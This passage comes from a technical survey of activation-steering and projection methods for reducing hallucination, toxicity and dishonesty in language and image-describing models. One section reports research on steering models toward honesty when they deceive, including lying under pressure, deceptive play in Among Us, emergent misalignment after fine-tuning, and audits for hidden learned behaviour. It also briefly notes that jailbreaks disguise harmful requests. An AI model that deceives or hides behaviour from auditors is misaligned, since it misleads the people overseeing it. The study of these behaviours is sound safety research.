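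The procedure then looked for directions that only some domains share. It removed three more directions using four truth types, and another six using only definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Finally, it ran INLP within each domain and took four directions from each. These domain-specific directions worked well in their own domain, but most were close to chance in the others.

The results show that probes can find directions of very different generality in the same activations, but not that the model computes truth in general and then adds specialised versions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a general direction might be a sum of specific ones. Finding five general directions also doesn't imply five separate general signals, because INLP often needs many rounds to remove a single difference between averages.

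The LEACE experiment described earlier gave evidence of intermediate cases. After the researchers erased one type of truth, the probes that still worked on their own type transferred to some domains and failed on others, and the pattern depended on which type had been erased. A projection fitted to one type of truth can therefore remove what several types share and still leave the other types detectable.

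### A small causal effect

Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions influence answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. They then added a fixed multiple of a truth direction to the feed-forward output at layer 15 and measured the change in

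log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are very small. If the correct answer was three times as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would make it 3.15 times as probable, and a change of −0.07 would make it 2.80 times.

The steering also had almost no effect where it would have been most useful, on the tenth of questions with the lowest starting ratios, where the model favoured the wrong answer. On the tenth where the model favoured the correct answer most strongly, specific directions raised the ratio by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less probable, without making the correct one more probable.

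That wrong answer came from another question, so it was often not the mistake the model would have made. The test also measured probabilities, not whether the model wrote fewer false answers. The specific directions may have done better partly because many came from factual data and SimpleQA is also factual. The direction from sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one.

A general direction can still be useful for detection, which requires a score that tends to be higher for false statements. A sum of specific signals can provide that score. Correction requires the model's later layers to depend on the direction in the right way, and here they hardly seemed to. However, Lee and colleagues found that projecting out a direction fitted to one dataset improved Qwen2.5 7B's choices on multiple-choice questions from that dataset. This result supports using an edit for a known task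 more than it supports using one edit for every task.

### Instructions and difficulty

Even for simple facts, truth directions can change with the instructions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or after a question asking whether the statement was correct. The truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles. Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences, but probes trained on the bare statements also lost accuracy at some layers when tested on statements that followed the question.

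Differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions, so the change does not seem to come from small details of phrasing. Asking for a judgement also made some probes generalize better. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred poorly to simple facts without instructions, but its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with any of the instructions. A probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 reached 0.96 on simple facts even without instructions, which is hard to explain if arithmetic and geography have entirely separate truth signals.

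How truth is represented also depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues found that truth occupied two dimensions, one of which reversed for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that these dimensions were about equally strong at the layer Bürger and colleagues used, but that the reversing one faded in later layers.

A probe can fail to generalize to a harder version of the same task. One task asked whether exactly two of a list of cities were in a given country. With two cities, the model could check each one, but with five it had to count. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on five cities reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained information that the first probe missed.

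The results for three-step arithmetic are more ambiguous. A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums, but under one instruction even a probe trained on three-step sums reached only 0.59. The model may not have computed whether those statements were true, which would leave little truth signal to find. Harder statements were also longer, which could explain some of the decline. For longer chains of reasoning, *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests that truth is linear only within clusters of similar reasoning, so each cluster may need its own direction.

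### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Hallucinations can also be divided by whether the model knows the answer. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the information, or even though it can answer correctly in other circumstances. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by asking each general knowledge question six times. It classified the failure as ignorance if all six answers were wrong, and treated the fact as known if all six were right. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

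They then asked the known questions in four new settings. One instructed the model to be truthful, one used a hesitant or otherwise distinctive persona, one described students who needed only a passing grade, and one used ordinary requests. The models now got about 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

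Steering confirmed that the two kinds of error differ. On one dataset, it corrected only 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance, even though the researchers fitted a separate direction for each kind. The gap makes sense because moving activations cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. For errors from ignorance, a more realistic goal is to make the model answer "I don't know."

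The settings often caused errors on different questions. For any two settings, only 29% to 47% of the questions that produced errors in either produced errors in both. Yet a probe trained in one setting to detect errors the model makes despite knowing the answer worked almost as well in the others, with a loss of less than 5%. This counts against strong context dependence, since the same signal seems to accompany these errors under different prompts.

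The result is compatible with Poulis and colleagues' findings. Simhi and colleagues always asked the model a factual question and changed the surrounding instructions, whereas Poulis and colleagues' directions changed most when the model was asked for a judgement at all. Both results suggest that the wording of a request matters less than the task it sets. The HACK probes show only that the errors can be detected across settings. Simhi and colleagues fitted their steering vectors separately within each setting, so they did not test whether one fixed edit would correct errors in all four.

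When models erred despite knowing the answer, they were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the data and the measure. Methods that make a model abstain when it is unsure missed many of these confident errors, while probes on the activations caught more. The confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than other errors, so they were not just random lapses.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides errors by cause into missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by something in the prompt, and unstable reasoning. In one case of distraction, a model had to name a musician on the Warner Bros. label who had not been associated with the All-Stars. It chose Eric Clapton, who had been associated with them, over Rod Stewart, apparently because it linked Clapton more strongly with the label.

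The mix of causes varied widely between benchmarks. On TriviaQA, which contains general knowledge questions, wrong knowledge accounted for about 48% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and distraction for 11%. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, wrong knowledge accounted for 7% and distraction for 47%. The rules for sorting errors differed between benchmarks, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a direction fitted to one benchmark could easily miss the main cause of error on another.

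Falsehoods that a model has learned as fact are especially hard to correct with an edit based on truth, because the model's activations may mark them as true, leaving no sign of error to remove. Results from small models also suggest that a single truth direction works best for facts the model knows. Vicidomini found that the single direction fell further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model could not produce increased.

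## One hallucination subspace against several in models that describe images

If different tasks have different truth directions, an edit that adapts to each input should remove more hallucination than a fixed one. The most direct test comes from models that describe images. These models turn a picture into a series of vectors and pass them, along with the user's request, to an ordinary language model that writes the answer. They often mention objects that aren't in the picture. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 described a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, but wrongly said the dog was on a chair and mentioned a dining table, a bowl and a clock that weren't there.

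### How Nullu builds one subspace

The Nullu method projects out the main directions in which a model's activations differ between false and accurate captions of the same image. GPT-3.5 wrote the false captions by adding plausible objects to the accurate ones, such as ones that often appear beside the real objects. Its developers averaged the activations over all tokens and computed a separate subspace for each layer in the upper half of the language model. For captioning, they removed 4 directions per layer from LLaVA-1.5, 8 from MiniGPT-4 and 32 from mPLUG-Owl2.

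One such subspace can cover several kinds of hallucination if its rank is high enough. But singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much of the difference they account for, so a low-rank subspace can miss rarer errors. Separate subspaces could prevent that, and could also leave a direction unedited on images where it carries useful information.

Yang and colleagues interpreted LLaVA's four directions by finding the output words that matched them best, which included "background", "nearby", "left" and "another". LLaVA also used such words often when describing distorted pictures, which suggests that the subspace partly reflects the language model's bias toward what descriptions usually contain. If many invented objects come from the same bias, one global edit is a reasonable remedy. However, the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers picked the most representative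 words for this comparison.

They also compared activations before and after the edit for 100 captions that Nullu had corrected. The changes had about ten times as much of their length inside the removed subspace as random vectors did. But removing a subspace tends to produce changes inside it whether or not the subspace is related to hallucination.

### Counting invented objects

In the main test, CHAIR, a model describes a photograph in detail, and the objects it mentions are checked against a list of those in the picture. One CHAIR score is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and another is the share of all object mentions that are invented. If a caption mentions a dog, a chair and a clock but the picture shows only the dog, the first score counts one caption with an invented object, and the second counts two invented mentions out of three. Neither score counts invented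 colours or positions.

POPE instead uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image, and half are about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set of questions, are common objects in the second, and are objects that often appear with the real ones in the third.

Nullu raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random set from 64.3% to 77.2%. The unedited model's accuracy and recall imply that it answered yes for 97% of the objects that were present and 68% of those that were absent. After the edit, it answered yes for only 24% of absent objects, but also for only 79% of those present.

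If the model's internal scores for present and absent objects are normally distributed with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84 before the edit and 0.85 after it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a general shift towards answering "no", with little improvement in telling present objects from absent ones. The same calculation gives slightly larger gains on the harder sets, from 0.74 to 0.78 and from 0.71 to 0.74.

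### Several subspaces, weighted for each image

Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Editing*, replaced Nullu's single subspace with several. Like Nullu, they used pairs of true and false captions, but they asked for false captions with wrong attributes and spatial relations as well as invented objects. They averaged each pair's activation difference over the layers to get one vector per image, then grouped these vectors into clusters with k-means. A singular value decomposition within each cluster gave its main directions. They used 7 subspaces of 4 directions each for LLaVA, 11 of 8 for MiniGPT-4, and 5 of 32 for mPLUG-Owl2.

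When a new image arrives, the method hides 70% of its important regions and runs the model on both the original and the masked copy. The change in activations indicates how the model behaves when it can see less and has to guess more. At each layer, the method measures how much of this change lies in each subspace. It converts these lengths into positive weights that add up to 1, sums the weights over the layers, and converts the sums into a final set of weights β₁, β₂ and so on. The edit is

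x' = (I − Σ β_k V_k V_kᵀ) x

where the columns of V_k are the directions of subspace k.

A temperature setting determines how selective the final weights are. Suppose there are two subspaces, and at each of 16 layers the change has length 2 in the first and length 1 in the second. The first conversion gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at each layer, which sum to 11.7 and 4.3 across the layers. At a temperature of 1, the second conversion gives the first subspace more than 99.9% of the weight. At a temperature of 10, the first subspace gets 68%, so the edit blends the two.

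This edit usually shrinks components instead of removing them, unless one subspace gets all the weight. Suppose the two subspaces contain the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The activation (2, 2) becomes (0.6, 1.4), and a second application gives (0.18, 0.98). A projection would change nothing the second time. Cheraghian and colleagues acknowledge that their edit is generally not a projection, but they list subspaces at right angles as an exception, which this example contradicts.

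Applying the edit once completely removes only the directions that lie in every subspace. When the weights are spread across the clusters, the edit therefore acts most strongly on the directions the clusters share, which a global edit would probably remove too.

Repeating the edit at successive layers also makes it less selective. With a weight of 0.3, one application leaves 70% of a component, and ten would leave about 3% if no block added any of it back. Blocks do add new content, so the amount left after ten should fall between those two figures. Editing more layers could still bring the method closer to removing every subspace from every image.

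### What the per-image weights add

The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object, along with the reported spread across repeated runs. The last column shows how much of the total reduction the single subspace achieved.

| Model | No edit | One subspace | Per-image weights | Share from one subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.40 ± 2.80 | 15.20 ± 0.60 | 14.60 ± 0.35 | 90% |
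| MiniGPT-4 | 32.40 ± 2.20 | 21.40 ± 1.00 | 21.01 ± 0.95 | 97% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.90 ± 0.90 | 15.60 ± 1.20 | 15.21 ± 1.01 | 95% |

Per-image weighting improved on Nullu by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or two to three captions in a sample of 500. The spreads of the two edits overlap in every model. The figures for Nullu and the unedited models are identical to those in Yang and colleagues' paper, so the researchers probably did not run the two edits side by side.

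The baseline makes both edits look slightly more effective than they are. Yang and colleagues tested Nullu on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable. Beam search alone reduced the unedited models' hallucination rates to 19.50% for LLaVA and 30.10% for MiniGPT-4. Measured from those rates, the single subspace accounts for 88% of the reduction in LLaVA and 96% in MiniGPT-4.

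The share of object mentions that are invented is a more sensitive measure. In LLaVA it fell from 7.08% to 5.30% with one subspace and to 4.92% with per-image weights. In mPLUG-Owl2 it fell from 8.62% to 5.77% and 5.46%. The spreads of the two edits don't overlap on this measure, so the small advantage of per-image weights is probably real. In a version of POPE that checks captions instead of asking questions, per-image weighting improved on Nullu's accuracy by 0.3 points in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and by 1.0 point in mPLUG-Owl2.

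Neither edit came close to eliminating hallucinations. Captions contained hallucinations at 66% to 75% of the original rate after Nullu and 65% to 72% after the per-image edit.

It is also unclear whether the small advantage comes from adapting to the image. Cheraghian and colleagues varied the number of subspaces, their rank and how the image was disturbed, but they did not test the same subspaces with equal weights for every image. The clustering also does not show that hallucination comes in seven or eleven distinct forms, because k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the data form a single cloud. CHAIR counts only objects, so it could not have captured much of the benefit of separating attribute errors from object errors.

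Better examples for finding a single subspace reduced hallucinations more than per-image weights did. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add objects to photographs instead of changing the captions. It paired the altered photographs with the original captions and projected out one subspace on every input. The share of captions containing hallucinations fell to 13.05% in LLaVA, 18.48% in MiniGPT-4 and 13.60% in mPLUG-Owl2. All three rates are lower than with per-image weights, although three of the researchers worked on both methods.

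Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, got similar results (12.80%, 19.40% and 14.00%) with another global edit. They argue that Nullu's subspace contains meaning that accurate captions also need. They therefore removed the part of the hallucinated activations that accurate captions could account for, then edited only the weights most closely aligned with what was left.

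Not every new source of examples helped. *VCE* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared clean images with noisy ones, which requires no false captions, and got 15.4%, 21.7% and 15.3%, about the same as Nullu.

Results for the same edit can also differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues measured 58.0% accuracy for Nullu on MiniGPT-4 with POPE's random questions, while the original study reported 77.2%. Small differences on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence unless the results come from the same set-up.

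### More directions and worse captions

Removing more directions can reduce hallucination further, but it lowers caption quality. Cheraghian and colleagues varied the number of directions in each of LLaVA's subspaces. They measured caption quality with BLEU, which scores a caption by how many words and short phrases it shares with reference captions.

| Directions per subspace | Captions with an invented object | BLEU |
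|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 15.6 |
| 8 | 14.5% | 14.2 |
| 16 | 13.2% | 13.4 |
| 32 | 12.5% | 12.9 |
| 64 | 11.3% | 12.7 |

Increasing the number of directions from 4 to 64 cut captions with hallucinations by 23% and BLEU by 19%. Seven subspaces of 64 directions each could affect up to 448 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaVA's activations. BLEU is a crude measure, because an accurate caption can use different words from the reference, but a fall of this size suggests the edit also removed useful information. The researchers chose 4 directions, the largest number in the table that did not reduce BLEU.

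Removing more directions from Nullu's single subspace did not steadily reduce hallucination. The rate was 20.2% with 2 directions, 15.2% with 4, 17.8% with 8 and 17.2% with 16. Huang and colleagues found almost the same pattern. A larger subspace removes everything a smaller one does and more, so the higher rate at 8 directions must come either from losing useful information or from noise in the test. Nullu's main result for LLaVA is the 15.2% from the best of these four settings, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

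### Repair in place of deletion

*From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moves a component to its typical value for accurate captions instead of setting it to zero. LEACE similarly resets a property to its average.

Their method, ResOT, uses 5,000 images with accurate and hallucinated captions. It finds the main directions of the activations for each kind of caption, then removes from the hallucinated directions whatever lies in the accurate subspace. The strongest remaining directions form a new subspace. Within it, the method estimates the average and covariance for each kind of caption and computes a map from one distribution to the other:

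z' = μ_F + A(z − μ_H)

Here z is the part of the activation inside the subspace, μ_F and μ_H are the averages for accurate (faithful) and hallucinated captions, and the matrix A adjusts the spread. Among all maps of this form that match the average and covariance, this one moves the activations least, which makes it an optimal transport map.

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the accurate captions' standard deviation to that of the hallucinated ones. Suppose accurate captions have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and hallucinated ones have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so A = 0.5. A value of 5, one standard deviation above the hallucinated average, moves to 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2, one standard deviation above the accurate average. Deletion would send every value to 0. It cannot reproduce the distribution of accurate values, whose average squared distance from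 0 is 1² + 1² = 2.

But the map would also move good activations, so a value of 1, typical of an accurate caption, would become 0. ResOT therefore includes a gate that compares the activation's likelihood under the two distributions and moves it further when it looks more like a hallucinated one.

The researchers had LLaVA write captions of up to 512 tokens, compared with 64 in the earlier tests. Longer captions gave the model more chances to make mistakes, and 51.4% of the captions from the unedited model contained an invented object. The next table separates the effect of the subspace from that of the operation. BLEU-1 counts only the single words a caption shares with the reference captions.

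| Edit | Captions with an invented object | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 17.4 |
| Repair in a random subspace | 51.6% | 17.5 |
| Repair in a Nullu-style subspace | 42.4% | 16.8 |
| Nullu | 39.4% | 15.8 |
| Deletion in the new subspace | 37.8% | 19.0 |
| Matching only the average in the new subspace | 32.0% | 21.4 |
| Full repair in the new subspace, no gate | 29.2% | 22.7 |
| Full repair in the new subspace, with gate | 29.2% | 23.3 |

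In the new subspace, repair clearly worked better than deletion, lowering the rate by a further 8.6 points and raising BLEU-1. But deletion alone accounted for 13.6 of the 22.2 points of total improvement. In a Nullu-style subspace, repair did worse than Nullu itself. That comparison is imperfect, because Nullu changes the weights and so affects every token, while ResOT changes only the latest token's activation. Still, it doesn't support the idea that Nullu would have worked better if it had repaired its components instead of deleting them. The advantage of repair seems to depend on choosing a suitable subspace.

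Matching only the average achieved 5.8 points of that 8.6-point advantage. This is ordinary steering, because it adds the same vector to every activation. Full repair without the gate is also a global edit, because its directions and rule are the same for every input. The gate slightly improved BLEU-1 but did not reduce hallucination, so adapting to the input contributed little, as with the per-image subspaces.

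A caption can also contain fewer invented objects because it is shorter or vaguer. GPT-4o rated the repaired LLaVA captions as more accurate than the originals (6.77 against 5.72 out of 10) but slightly less detailed (5.81 against 6.09). On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, repair reduced the share of responses with hallucinations from 35.4% to 25.1%. The share of real objects mentioned hardly changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%, so the model was not simply leaving objects out. Nullu did worse than no edit on this test, with hallucinations in 37.8% of responses.

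Zhao and colleagues note that they fitted the map on complete captions but applied it during generation, when activations may be distributed differently. They also focused mainly on invented objects. On MMHal-Bench, whose 96 questions also cover attributes, counting and spatial relations, LLaVA hallucinated on 62 questions without an edit, 63 with Nullu and 57 with repair. Separate subspaces for different kinds of error might help more on a test like this than on CHAIR.

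## Edits that act only on some inputs

Choosing a subspace for each image reduced hallucination only slightly more than using one fixed subspace. But a conditional edit can also leave good answers unchanged, an advantage that counting failures doesn't measure. This matters most for refusal and agreement, where a global edit also damages behaviour that was right.

An edit can depend on the input in three ways: whether it acts, how strongly, and in which direction. One formula covers all three:

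x' = x + g(x) a(x) v(x)

Here g(x) is a gate, equal to 1 if the edit acts and 0 if it doesn't, a(x) is the strength, and v(x) is the direction. Ordinary steering uses the same three values for every input. Projection also keeps the gate and direction constant, but its strength is −(x·r), whether or not the answer needs correcting. Per-image subspaces change the direction for each image, and kernel-based edits vary it smoothly with the activation.

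Some useful edits are possible only with a gate. In the earlier example, where one entry represents agreement and the other a false claim, no linear edit could change only sycophantic agreement, (1, 1). An edit with a gate that opens only when the two entries add up to more than 1.5 can subtract 1 from the first entry of (1, 1) and leave the other inputs unchanged.

### How gate errors add up

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and an edit fixes 90% of the failures it is applied to but spoils 20% of the good answers. Applied to every input, the edit fixes 90 failures and spoils 180 good answers, so the total number of failures rises to 190. If a gate applies the edit to only 80% of the failures and 5% of the good inputs, the edit fixes 72 failures and spoils 9 good answers, so the total falls to 37.

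| Edit | Failures left | Good answers spoiled | Total bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Applied everywhere | 10 | 180 | 19.0% |
| Gated | 28 | 9 | 3.7% |

Applying the edit to every input fixes nine in ten of the original failures but nearly doubles the total number of bad answers. Adding the gate lowers that total because the edit then breaks fewer good answers. However, 28 of the original failures remain with the gate, compared with 10 without it, and in 20 of those 28 cases the gate did not apply the edit.

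Most of the remaining failures therefore now come from the gate rather than the edit, so a better edit would not help much. An edit that fixed every failure it was applied to would lower the total only from 3.7% to 2.9%. With the original edit, a gate that caught 95% of failures would lower it to 2.35%.

In general, the share of bad answers is

p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)fs

where p is the failure rate, c is the share of failures the gate catches, e is the share of those the edit fixes, f is the share of good inputs on which the gate opens, and s is the share of those the edit spoils. If only 1% of inputs fail, the same gate and edit give 1.27% bad answers, which is worse than no edit. The good inputs then so outnumber the failures that even rare false alarms cost more than the edit gains.

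The calculation also assumes that the failures a gate misses are no harder or more serious than the ones it catches. This is optimistic for jailbreaks, since people write them to make harmful requests look harmless.

### Switching an edit on and off

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early gated method called CAST. It uses one vector to recognise a kind of prompt and another to change the answer.

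To build the condition vector, which is used to detect harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and found the direction along which these averages varied most.

For a new prompt, CAST projects the activation onto the condition vector and computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection. If the activation is (3, 4) and the condition vector is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. In practice, CAST also applies a nonlinear function to the projection. CAST searches for the layer and threshold that best separate the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, CAST applied its edit when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

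Once the gate opens, CAST adds a behaviour vector while the model writes its answer. The refusal vector came from 100 instructions, each followed by typical openings of a refusal or a helpful answer. With CAST, Hermes refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Without the gate, the same kind of vector raised refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts.

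However, the harmless prompts used to fit the gate and those used to test it all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the test could not show how the gate would treat other kinds of harmless requests.

A gate can also use a signal that the model already produces. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes outputs text for recordings that contain no speech. It transcribed a recording of a rooster as "i'm the best" and one of a jackhammer as "thank you". Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and discards the transcript if that probability is above 0.6.

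Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared Whisper's activations on non-speech recordings for which it invented text with its activations on those it correctly left blank. As in Nullu, they applied singular value decomposition to the differences to find a subspace to project out. In the largest model, large-v3, this subspace had rank 4, and they removed it at a single layer.

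One tested version always applied the projection, and another used a gate. The gated version first runs Whisper normally. If the no-speech probability is at least 0.05, it transcribes the recording again with the projection. The projection tends to raise that probability for non-speech recordings, so Whisper discards more of the invented transcripts. The table gives the results for large-v3.

| Measure | No edit | Always on | Gated |
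|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text, ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 44.25% | 1.50% | 8.38% |
| Invented text, UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 76.08% | 0.87% | 2.74% |
| Invented text, FSD50K (varied sounds) | 21.35% | 0.18% | 1.15% |
| Word error rate, clear speech | 4.06% | 12.95% | 6.17% |
| Word error rate, harder speech | 5.87% | 13.13% | 6.57% |
| Clear speech wrongly discarded | 0.04% | 10.50% | 2.86% |
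| Harder speech wrongly discarded | 0.00% | 11.47% | 1.40% |

The constant projection removed more invented text than the gated version, but it also made Whisper discard about a tenth of real speech. The gate prevented most of that loss but let some invented text through. The two versions do the same thing once the gate opens, so the gap between their failure rates on ESC-50, 8.38% with the gate and 1.50% without it, must come from recordings on which the gate stayed closed. Those recordings therefore account for at least four-fifths of the gated version's remaining failures on ESC-50.

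The gate mattered less in the smallest model, where the gated projection left invented text in 1.53% of ESC-50 recordings and the constant projection in 1.50%. A separate voice detector, which removes non-speech before Whisper runs, was also competitive. It left invented text in 5.24% of recordings on average, compared with 4.09% for the gated projection in large-v3, and did not cause any speech to be wrongly discarded. If a reliable detector is available, removing the problem input can be better than editing the model.

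### Varying the strength

A gate that is either open or closed treats a borderline token the same way as an obvious one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced it with a number h between 0 and 1:

x' = (1 − h)x + h T(x)

Here T(x) is the activation after any steering method. A linear classifier uses the activation at each token to compute h, the probability that the token belongs to undesired text. For the tests on toxic language, the classifier was trained on the average activation of each of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, because there were no labels showing which words made a sentence toxic.

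One demonstration steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Without the gate, the model turned a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into text about computer code, but with the gate it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

The toxicity comparison uses each method at the strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping the loss of general ability within fixed limits. The table gives the percentage of toxic output.

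| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Fixed vector with variable strength | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Variable strength worked better than the fixed vector in all three models. But in Gemma, CAST left three times as much toxicity as a fixed vector with no gate, so a conditional edit is not always better than a global one.

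A later method, GAPS, adds a gate for each entry of the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, apply it on top of either CAST or the variable-strength method. An entry has to pass two tests before they edit it:

- Its values must differ reliably between desired and undesired examples. With 700 examples of each kind, this means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.
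- Its current value must be more probable under a bell curve fitted to the undesired examples than under one fitted to the desired examples.

Suppose steering subtracts 2 from every entry and the activation is (1.9, 0.3, 1.8). The first two entries are typically 2 for toxic text and 0 for other text, with equal spread. The third is unrelated to toxicity. Ordinary steering gives (−0.1, −1.7, −0.2). GAPS changes only the first entry, giving (−0.1, 0.3, 1.8), because the second already has a normal value for non-toxic text and the third fails the reliability test. Since GAPS leaves out different entries at different tokens, it changes the direction of the edit as well as its strength.

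In Gemma 3 4B, variable strength alone cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS cut it to 0.48%. The test of the current value alone cut it to 1.26%, compared with 2.06% for the reliability test alone. The gain was smaller in Qwen3 1.7B, where toxicity fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with variable strength and to 2.32% with GAPS added. In that model, the test of the current value alone did better than full GAPS, at 1.86%. Fereidouni and colleagues reported the best result for each method across a range of strengths, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

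An edit's strength can also depend on the distance from a desired state. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used this idea to make models more honest. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B a role and a mistake to account for, such as having missed a security flaw in a code review. For each of 50 such situations, the model wrote one answer when told to be truthful and another when told to deflect. The researchers then trained a classifier on the activations to find an honesty direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest answers.

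Tokens on the honest side of the boundary stay as they are. For the others, one method moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side, and another reflects it across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target at 4. The target method moves tokens at 1.9 and −1 to 4, while reflection moves them to 2.1 and 5.

The difference matters when the gate opens by mistake. In Llama, activations from ordinary tasks often lay near the honesty boundary or on the wrong side of it. The target method moved these activations far and reduced the model's general ability. Reflection hardly moved those near the boundary and preserved ability best. Steering every token by the same amount did the most damage overall and made long conversations more repetitive.

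The direction also worked in situations unlike those it came from. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Test | Before | Target method | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty when instructed or pressed to lie (MASK) | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by honest players in Among Us | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK honesty after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players. The fine-tuned model in the last row had emergent misalignment, and the direction came from the model before it was fine-tuned. In AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The investigator succeeded in about 80–90% of cases with the two methods, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

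These results are better evidence for a shared direction than against one. The same honesty direction worked whether the dishonesty came from instructions, the incentives of a game or fine-tuning. However, the misaligned model's MASK scores measure only its honesty, not whether its advice is safe.

### Varying the direction

Sometimes no fixed strength helps because different inputs need opposite corrections. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, where models judged whether arguments were logically valid. Models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is plausible, and to reject a valid one if its conclusion is absurd.

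The steering vector was the mean activation for right judgements minus the mean activation for wrong ones. Steering with it improved the balance between accuracy and bias in most models, but no fixed strength did so in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. The models became more accurate on valid arguments when steered in one direction and on invalid arguments when steered in the other.

Their method, K-CAST, chooses the sign separately for each argument. It stores the activations of labelled training arguments and finds those most similar to the new argument's activations. If most of these come from valid arguments, it steers in the direction that helps with valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

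K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. A version of CAST that compared the activation with one average vector for each class reached only 81.0%. K-CAST also reduced Llama's sensitivity to plausibility, measured as an average gap in accuracy between different kinds of argument, from 17.5 to 4.0 points. In Qwen, K-CAST left accuracy at 85.3% and reduced the gap from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

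The neighbours' labels in K-CAST, "valid" and "invalid", are also the possible answers to the task, so the method predicts the right answer and then pushes the model towards it. Its impressive result for Llama suggests that the model's activations contain information about validity that the model does not fully use. The two signs need not correspond to two different failures, because they may just push the model towards the two answers.

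An edit for sycophancy would have the same problem. The gate would have to detect whether the user is right in order to select more or less agreement, and detecting that reliably is already much of the task.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead learned a matrix Δ that computes a steering vector from each activation:

x' = x + λΔx

where λ sets the strength. They wanted Δx to be almost zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. To protect harmless prompts, they found the directions in which those prompts' activations hardly vary from zero and allowed Δ to use only those directions, known as the null space. Within this limit, they fitted Δ so that it turned the activations of harmful prompts into r as nearly as possible.

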